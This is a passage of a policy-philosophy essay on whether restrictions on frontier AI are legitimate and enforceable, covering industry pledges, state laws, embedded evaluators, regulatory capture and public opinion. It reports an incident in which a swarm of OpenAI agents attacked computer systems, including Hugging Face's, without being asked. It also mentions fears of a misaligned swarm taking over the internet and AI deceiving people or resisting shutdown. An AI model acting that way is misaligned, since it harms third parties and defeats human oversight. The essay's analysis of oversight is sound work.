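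This idea may help the instrumentalists more than it helps Estlund. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that if such consent bound people at all, it would bind them to whichever procedure solved the problem best. That procedure might be rule by experts, which Estlund wanted to avoid. *Authority and Expertise* suggests a limit on expert authority that doesn't depend on what everyone could accept. Such authority has to make up for other people's unreliability, so it fails if they are just as unreliable when they try to obey. A legislator who can't judge whether a model is dangerous may be equally unable to judge which AI expert to believe.

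### Carlsmith on the dangers of restraint

An instrumentalist also has to count the harm a restriction can do. Carlsmith supports slowing AI when safety requires it, and wants governments to prepare by "building the brakes". But his largest worry about such restraint is that it might concentrate power.

Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulation, because a regulator can allow or halt development without owning the technology. America's aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Keeping regulation separate from development is much harder between rival countries. If the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, it might have to reveal its most valuable secrets to inspectors who could pass them to China. Countries could avoid this by merging their work into a single project, or one country could become strong enough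 to impose its own rules. Either would put great power over AI in very few hands. Unrestrained development could do the same, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and a slowdown might give societies time to build better checks and balances.

Howard opposed licensing partly because he thought it could leave a few groups with the best models and make them more powerful than any state. Carlsmith also thinks democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries, which might then use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. He criticises people concerned about AI safety for being too unwilling to admit that this is a real drawback. It is particularly awkward for instrumentalists, since a cap that prevented one disaster could make another more likely.

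A restriction may also last longer than the reason for it. Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year worldwide, and assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year cuts the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. Once safety research slows, waiting does more harm than good. A government that insisted on a formal proof of safety, or on near-total agreement among scientists, might keep a ban long after that point.

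*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* goes further and argues that there is a considerable chance a pause would turn into an indefinite ban. It cites restrictions involving human genomes, which governments may never lift unless they become impossible to enforce. Carlsmith prefers standards that developers can realistically meet, applied again at each new level of capability, to one long pause.

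### Support won through accidents and unrest

Even if a sound restriction needs no one's support to be legitimate, it needs a good deal of support to pass and survive. An exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* is about how campaigners might get that support. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had argued that safety work may backfire, because preventing small accidents also prevents the warnings that could persuade people to ban dangerous research. They proposed using accidents, when they happen, to win a ban.

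Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that an accident would bring about a ban. It would have to be frightening enough to make people act but not so bad that it is too late, and a dangerous AI system might give no warning at all. They also doubt that it is morally acceptable for campaigners to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They suggest using anger over lost jobs instead. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries might demand a ban on frontier research, which would protect humanity from extinction as a by-product.

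Disturbingly, they think campaigners might beforehand support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income, because slow change would let workers adjust. "Workers need to feel the pain", they write. They admit that such strategies are "at the very least, ethically dubious", and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power. They argue in defence that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence is fair for a firm that wants cheaper production, but much weaker for someone who speeds up the layoffs to make people angry.

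In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne insist that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense, and only want to be ready to turn an accident into policy. They know of no good example of unrest permanently ending automation in a whole field, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that angry workers in America have little influence on China, and that the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

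Openly using an accident to argue for a law is ordinary politics. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Citing the deaths didn't make the law less legitimate, because voters knew what had happened and why the reformers wanted the law.

Secretly making things worse is different. If a locksmith leaves his neighbours' gate open, waits for a burglary and then sells them all new locks, the locks may be excellent and the neighbours may really want them. But he has hidden the fact that would have mattered most to their decision, so their agreement doesn't excuse him. Sterri and Skjelbred see part of this problem. They think the plan would require one group of campaigners to speed up automation while another organised the workers, and that it might be self-defeating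 if it became public. If it works only while its supporters don't understand it, they can't have given informed consent to it.

A ban won this way might still be legitimate. If a legislature passed it by proper means, Estlund could accept it as the result of a fair procedure, at least if the deception hadn't corrupted the debate. Arneson would ask whether governments that make decisions this way do well over time, and they probably don't. For an instrumentalist, the workers' support helps to pass the ban but adds nothing to its legitimacy, and that support may not last. Suppose 60 per cent of voters back a ban, half of them only to save their jobs. If the government then offers everyone a generous income, support could fall to 30 per cent while the risk of extinction stays the same.

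### Expiry dates and other limits

Governments have often failed to keep temporary powers temporary, and an expiry date does little if the official who holds the power can also extend it. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

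South Africa's constitution is stricter. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. A majority of members can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent. A similar rule for a training cap, probably with longer periods, would answer the worry that restrictions outlast their reasons, because supporters would have to keep making the case for them. But it would also let a minority end a cap while the danger was still growing. Sterri and Skjelbred also warn that investors might fund research during a ban and release much more powerful systems as soon as it ended. Replacing an expiring cap with Carlsmith's staged standards would be safer than having no rules at all.

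Limiting what the regulator may do is a better answer to the fear of concentrated power. The regulator could be allowed to stop a training run but not to build models itself or use what it learns against political opponents. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring transparency. Bostrom similarly proposes a surveillance system that runs only when several independent parties give permission. However, these limits would not stop authoritarian countries from gaining ground during a pause.

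Regular review by outsiders, with as much evidence published as security allows, would help meet Raz's requirement that people be able to tell whether an authority deserves obedience. It would also give Estlund's sceptical voter something better than an expert's word. The reviewers would need to see the regulator's successes and its mistakes, including safe models it wrongly stopped.

A later public vote would go furthest towards satisfying those who think the affected public must decide. It wouldn't amount to consent at the time of the restriction, just as a patient's thanks after surgery don't mean she agreed to it while unconscious. People who died waiting for a treatment couldn't take part, and the vote wouldn't satisfy a Lockean developer who had endangered nobody. It would also have to come while the government could still reverse the restriction, because voting no would change very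 little if officials had already dismantled the chip factories.

If an instrumentalist promises such a vote, loses it and keeps the cap anyway, the vote was only for show. If she instead lifts a cap that she still believes is necessary, she seems to have admitted that protecting people isn't all that matters. Arneson gives her an answer, that governments that keep such promises protect people better in the long run. But this answer is weak if the danger is extinction, because there may not be a long run.

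## Whether restrictions work without the companies' cooperation

Even if AI companies have no right to a say over a restriction, a government may be unable to enforce it without their help. The companies could then effectively veto the restriction by refusing to cooperate.

An AI company can cooperate with a rule it never agreed to. A court can order it to hand over documents and let inspectors into its offices, and can fine it if it refuses. Candour is much harder to compel, such as an engineer volunteering a worrying result that no inspector knew to ask about.

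How much help a government needs from AI companies depends on the restriction. It can close a data centre by cutting off the electricity, and it can limit the supply of advanced chips by controlling the few companies that make them. But it needs more help to restrict dangerous models, because electricity use doesn't show whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing a finished model is not enough. Its main example is an incident this summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo hopes to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion,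 but the point about timing seems right.

A company that keeps officials out may just end up with a blunter restriction. Officials who can't see whether a model is dangerous can still count chips, and they may set a low cap on them to be safe. Careful companies therefore have a reason to cooperate even with a regulator whose authority they deny.

### Promises, requests and an accord

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment that had been in its safety policy since 2023, to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals raced ahead. Carlsmith's race between two developers shows that this argument has some merit,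 since a company that holds back while its rival rushes may leave the world in more danger. But the commitment had been meant for this situation, and nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 have now signed. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement, and stressed that it was not a call to stop.

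The letter's signatories wanted someone to build mechanisms for slowing or stopping AI development, but they did not agree to any limit and left open who would use the mechanisms and when. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

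His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, working inside its offices, much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and did not promise to slow down if its rivals carried on.

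Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably to the essay, but their praise doesn't commit them to following its recommendations. In late September Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That decision at least applies to his own company, but OpenAI could delay the share sale and still go ahead with training runs.

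By then, some chatbot subscribers had already sued the four companies. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that they filed the suit on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers could complain that a slowdown leaves them paying the same price for a worse chatbot.

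The antitrust case looks weak on the public statements alone. Two executives can like the same essay without agreeing to anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour is not enough to allege a conspiracy. An actual agreement to slow down would be much easier to challenge. In 1978 an association of engineers argued to the Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that the engineers couldn't exempt themselves from it just because they thought it was dangerous.

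Companies are, however, allowed to lobby together for a law that restricts them all. So even if every frontier company wanted a slowdown, it might still need an act of Congress, because their consent would not make it legal under American law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

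### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI models, are not on the list.

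Each company agreed to the same four layers of control. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) includes most of the text. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

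The six companies actually consented to this, and it goes beyond disclosure. But none of them agreed to slow down, cap training compute or let an outsider stop a training run. The auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company largely decides what is intended. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any way of enforcing it. A company that skipped the outside audit would break no new rule. If it advertised the audit anyway, it might break existing American law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission usually brings such cases. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies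 that would deal with bad actors, but not the Commission.

The signatories also differ about what they signed. The text says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, and Zuckerberg said much the same. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an accomplishment in itself. A company's signature doesn't show whether it hoped the accord would lead to a law or make one unnecessary.

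By December, the clearest evidence that anyone was keeping these promises came from Anthropic. On 18 September the company announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture, under which each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on the capacity to evaluate models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees equipment and desks, but could make them remove certain sensitive findings from what they published.

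In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still thought a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He also described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards these principles, which it hoped "to formalize over time". The essay also disclosed a delay to training at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A voluntary delay is welcome, but the company can also choose to end it.

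Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought that they could pass a bill through Congress but that the White House might not welcome it.

### Agreeing to be bound and asking to bind others

When an executive says he supports a restriction, he may mean that his company will follow it whatever anyone else does. Anthropic has said this about embedded evaluators, and used to say it about pausing. He may instead mean that his company will slow down if its rivals do too, which is roughly Anthropic's position on pacing. Or he may want the government to impose a rule on everyone, including competitors that haven't agreed to it.

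A company that asks for a law covering itself has consented to that law in any ordinary sense, at least if Congress passes something close to what it asked for. But it can't consent for its rivals. If Congress required embedded evaluators at every frontier company because Amodei had asked it to, a Lockean would still ask whether Musk had agreed. Musk's favourable reply in September doesn't show that he had, since he may have liked the general idea but hate the bill.

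A company may also lose little by asking the government to bind its rivals. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would mostly cost other companies money. Support for a limit on capabilities would be better evidence of sincerity, but the type of limit matters. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 80. If a law forbids anyone to exceed 110, the rival can catch up. If the law instead lets every company improve by at most 10 per cent a year, and both improve by that much, the leader stays ahead and the gap widens from 20 points to 22 in the first year. A leader that supports the growth limit may be sincere, but its support for a fixed ceiling would be much more convincing.

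### Four state bills

State bills show what happens when companies oppose a restriction. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it didn't cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

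OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several of them. They dropped a planned new agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and largely stopped the state from seeking penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged him to sign it. He vetoed it that September, saying that a law based on the size of models would miss small but dangerous ones and ignore how people used them.

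Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Several technology trade groups opposed it. Legislators removed a provision that would eventually have required outside audits. The law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law does not include a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047.

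New York's RAISE Act shrank in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Meanwhile Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for OpenAI, was a major donor to a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors.

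Illinois went against this trend, requiring audits ten months after California's legislators dropped them in 2025. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. But it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

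Political opposition seems to have affected how much state AI laws demand more than whether the states have laws at all. California and New York both ended up requiring companies mainly to disclose what they were doing, rather than to make their models safe enough. The California bills are only weak evidence that a law needs the support of at least one frontier company. SB 1047 had no unqualified support from these companies, apart from Musk's, and failed, while SB 53 had Anthropic's support and passed. But California's legislature had approved SB 1047 by a wide margin, and it failed because of one governor's decision.

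None of this shows that companies would disobey a stricter law, and there is little evidence yet on whether they obey even the mild ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Whoever was right, an outside group could make the accusation only because the law had required OpenAI to publish the framework.

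### Why people obey

The best-known evidence that obedience depends on more than punishment comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In the spring of 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents, and a year later they reinterviewed 804 of them. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked whether people felt obliged to obey the law, what they thought of the police and the courts, and how fairly the police and the courts had treated them.

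Tyler reported the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who regarded the authorities as legitimate said they broke the law less often, even after he controlled for age, sex, income and expected punishment. The effect was modest, and people's own moral views predicted their behaviour better. Fear of being caught added little to the prediction once he had accounted for the other factors. Among people who had dealt with the police or the courts, those who felt fairly treated thought better of the authorities afterwards, and the fairness of the procedure mattered more than whether they had won. For most people, fairness meant that officials were honest, tried to be impartial and listened to their side.

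The study relies on what people admitted over the telephone, and it can't fully separate cause from effect, because law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, criminologists who reviewed this research in 2017, found little good evidence that treating people fairly makes them obey the law more.

Applying the study to AI companies takes some care, because a government can watch five companies fairly closely. The police can't watch everyone who might drop litter, so a city depends on its residents' goodwill. Few people calculate the likely fine before they litter, but a frontier company's lawyers will have done so when it decides whether to exceed a training cap. In that respect punishment should work better on AI companies than it did on Tyler's respondents, provided the fine is large enough to matter to them.

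But the thousands of engineers at these companies decide whether to report a strange result, and they are much more like the people Tyler interviewed. If they think a cap is legitimate, a company will find it hard to cheat on a large scale, because someone is likely to tell the regulator. The 1,171 signatures on the July letter suggest that many of them would be willing to respect a limit. Protecting whistleblowers may help a regulator more than the goodwill of chief executives.

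Australian nursing homes are a closer comparison. The sociologists Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied them in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and found that homes whose managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy tended to improve their compliance by the next inspection. But a nursing home is still very different from a company worth a trillion dollars, and the study covered several hundred homes, while five AI companies are too few for the same statistical analysis.

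Even taken at face value, all this evidence supports giving companies a fair hearing, not a veto. Tyler's respondents had no say over the speed limit, but they wanted the police to listen to them, and many who lost their cases still thought the system was fair.

### How chemical companies came round

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging case, because it restricted a small number of large firms and worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent most of the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak for strict controls. DuPont was one of five American producers, about as many as there are American companies at the frontier of AI.

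The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other countries did not. By the mid-1980s American producers faced possible further limits at home that their European competitors would escape. In September 1986 their lobby group backed international limits on the growth of CFC production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve production and consumption, more than the companies had wanted. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the science didn't justify a dramatic cut. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out.

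The companies' support helped, but it came late and partly because they expected regulation anyway. American producers wanted their rivals bound by the same rules, much as Anthropic does now. A defender of AI restrictions can fairly conclude that governments shouldn't wait for companies to agree, since a credible threat of restriction may persuade the companies.

The comparison with DuPont is weaker for companies that depend on AI. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI, and no harmless substitute for a frontier model would earn them as much. They have much more to lose than DuPont did, so they would probably resist a tight limit for longer. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont in this respect because they make most of their money from advertising.

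Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission. After 2012, the level of CFC-11 fell more slowly than expected. Researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after they published their findings. Training a frontier AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. A regulator can spot a huge data centre from outside, but without access to the company it can't tell whether the centre is training a new model or serving customers.

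On the other hand, governments needed chemical companies to invent and manufacture the replacements, which is hard to compel. A cap on AI training mostly requires companies to refrain from something. Pacing requires more of them, because it is meant to gain time for safety research, and much of the expertise for that research is inside the companies. An unwilling company could comply fully with the pacing rules and spend the extra months on something other than safety, such as advertising.

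### Who should write the rules

If regulators need the companies' knowledge, they will have to talk to the companies and may end up adopting their point of view. Economists call it regulatory capture when a body set up to regulate an industry comes to serve it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business.

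Karpf thinks this is what will happen if the AI industry shapes its own regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs them with heavy fines.

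Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If an evaluator at the next desk has the same skills and earns a fifth as much, she will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and may be reluctant to annoy the people who could hire her. If Anthropic's own backers match the salary, her independence is doubtful. He thinks the arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts Andersen approved until Enron collapsed in 2001.

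Gyges (2026) makes the same complaint about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Accenture's position is awkward because it had already announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Andersen was in a similar position, since it sold consulting services to the company it was auditing.

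Anthropic partly concedes the point in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

The best reply to Karpf is that his arguments are good reasons to make supervision compulsory, which is what Amodei has asked for. In June, before the first of the two essays, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). It would be odd to reject a requirement because a company bound by it supports it. The ozone layer is recovering even though DuPont supported international limits on CFCs largely for commercial reasons.

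METR's conduct since October also counts a little against Karpf and Gyges. On 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same sort of reason, and readers of the published version can't tell whether Anthropic is hiding something.

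Karpf is still right that details matter, as the state laws show, since California and New York both dropped provisions that companies disliked. But a legislature can take evidence from Anthropic without letting it draft the bill, and can hear from smaller competitors, who have good reason to point out a clause that would shut them out. It can also decide who pays for evaluations. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. A similar law for AI could charge every frontier developer a fee, let a public body choose the evaluators, and bar them for, say, two years from taking jobs at companies they had inspected. It could also let the public body, rather than the company, make the final decision on redactions. Companies would have to give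 the evaluators access whether or not they agreed to these terms.

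## What the public wants, and whether opinion counts as consent

A government that restricts AI companies against their will is likely to claim public support, and in the United States it could cite plenty of evidence. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a Chicago research organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast.

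Other pollsters got much the same result earlier in the year. YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent around the beginning of June, and 71 per cent with a similar question a few weeks before. In February the figure was 63 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let respondents say they weren't sure, which 16 per cent did, and only 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly.

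Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, came closer to asking about policy. Respondents chose one of four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had similarly found twelve days earlier that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

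*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In one, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. But the question was about daily life, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools could count as concerned without having heard of superintelligence.

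People also have different reasons for thinking AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which a cap on training compute might do nothing to prevent. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent).

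Americans are also gloomier about AI than most of the world. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of 32 countries, found that 35 per cent of Americans thought AI's effect on society today was negative and 10 per cent thought it positive, while most of the rest called it mixed. It also found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) similarly reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users fear more for the future. So a majority of Americans in favour of slowing AI development may not represent a majority of the people affected.

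### The poll behind the call for a ban

The figure that supporters of a ban on superintelligence quote most is also 64 per cent. It comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults that the consultancy Bryson Gillette ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence published the results three days before the Statement, and some readers took the figure to measure agreement with the Statement.

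Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Neither answer mentions the Statement's two conditions, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Some of the 34 per cent might be satisfied if a government laboratory confirmed that a system was safe, even if most voters still objected to it.

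The figure for the other side is also misleading. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at 5 per cent, but that counts only people who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counted 16 per cent as "bought in", including people who would leave development to normal business processes. "Normal business processes" describes what companies were doing in 2025 at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. The fairer comparison is therefore 64 per cent to 16 per cent, which is still four to one.

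In another part of the survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. But at least as many supported "regulation like software" as supported the pause, so more than a quarter of respondents must have supported both, although companies normally release software without asking anyone's permission. People often agree with whatever a pollster suggests, especially when they can agree with several options. A year later, Quinnipiac made people choose a single option, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop. Opinion may have shifted, but the question format probably explains much of the gap.

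Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and found that 72 per cent of those with high scores opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. This is some evidence that the opposition doesn't come from ignorance. However, respondents got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so anyone who had read about the dangers was likely to do well. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46 per cent in favour.

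### When the question names a cost

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, so polls are more informative when they ask what people would sacrifice for it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. Eighty-one per cent thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and moving fast to stay ahead of China, and about eight in ten chose careful development.

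Surprisingly, support for caution was higher in these polls than in those that mentioned no drawback. This is probably partly because people had to choose between two answers, even if they thought the present pace was about right. The wording also favoured caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. The alternative was rushing and risking mistakes, which few people would choose in any field.

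Support for slowing AI development is lower when the case for speed is described fairly. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) told respondents that faster development would bring technology that "makes our lives better and our economies richer", and that some people feared for safety. Forty-seven per cent favoured slowing down, 24 per cent speeding up and 29 per cent neither. A collection of polls from 2023 by AI Impacts shows how much wording can change the result. In one, 33 per cent wanted to slow AI down, 11 per cent to accelerate it and 39 per cent to keep about the same pace. In another, 75 per cent thought "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than regulation that slowed it down.

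Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to politicians. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked voters how the United States should use its lead in AI. Half wanted it to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful system, and 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible. But neither option had the United States holding back while China went ahead, which is what opponents of a pause fear most.

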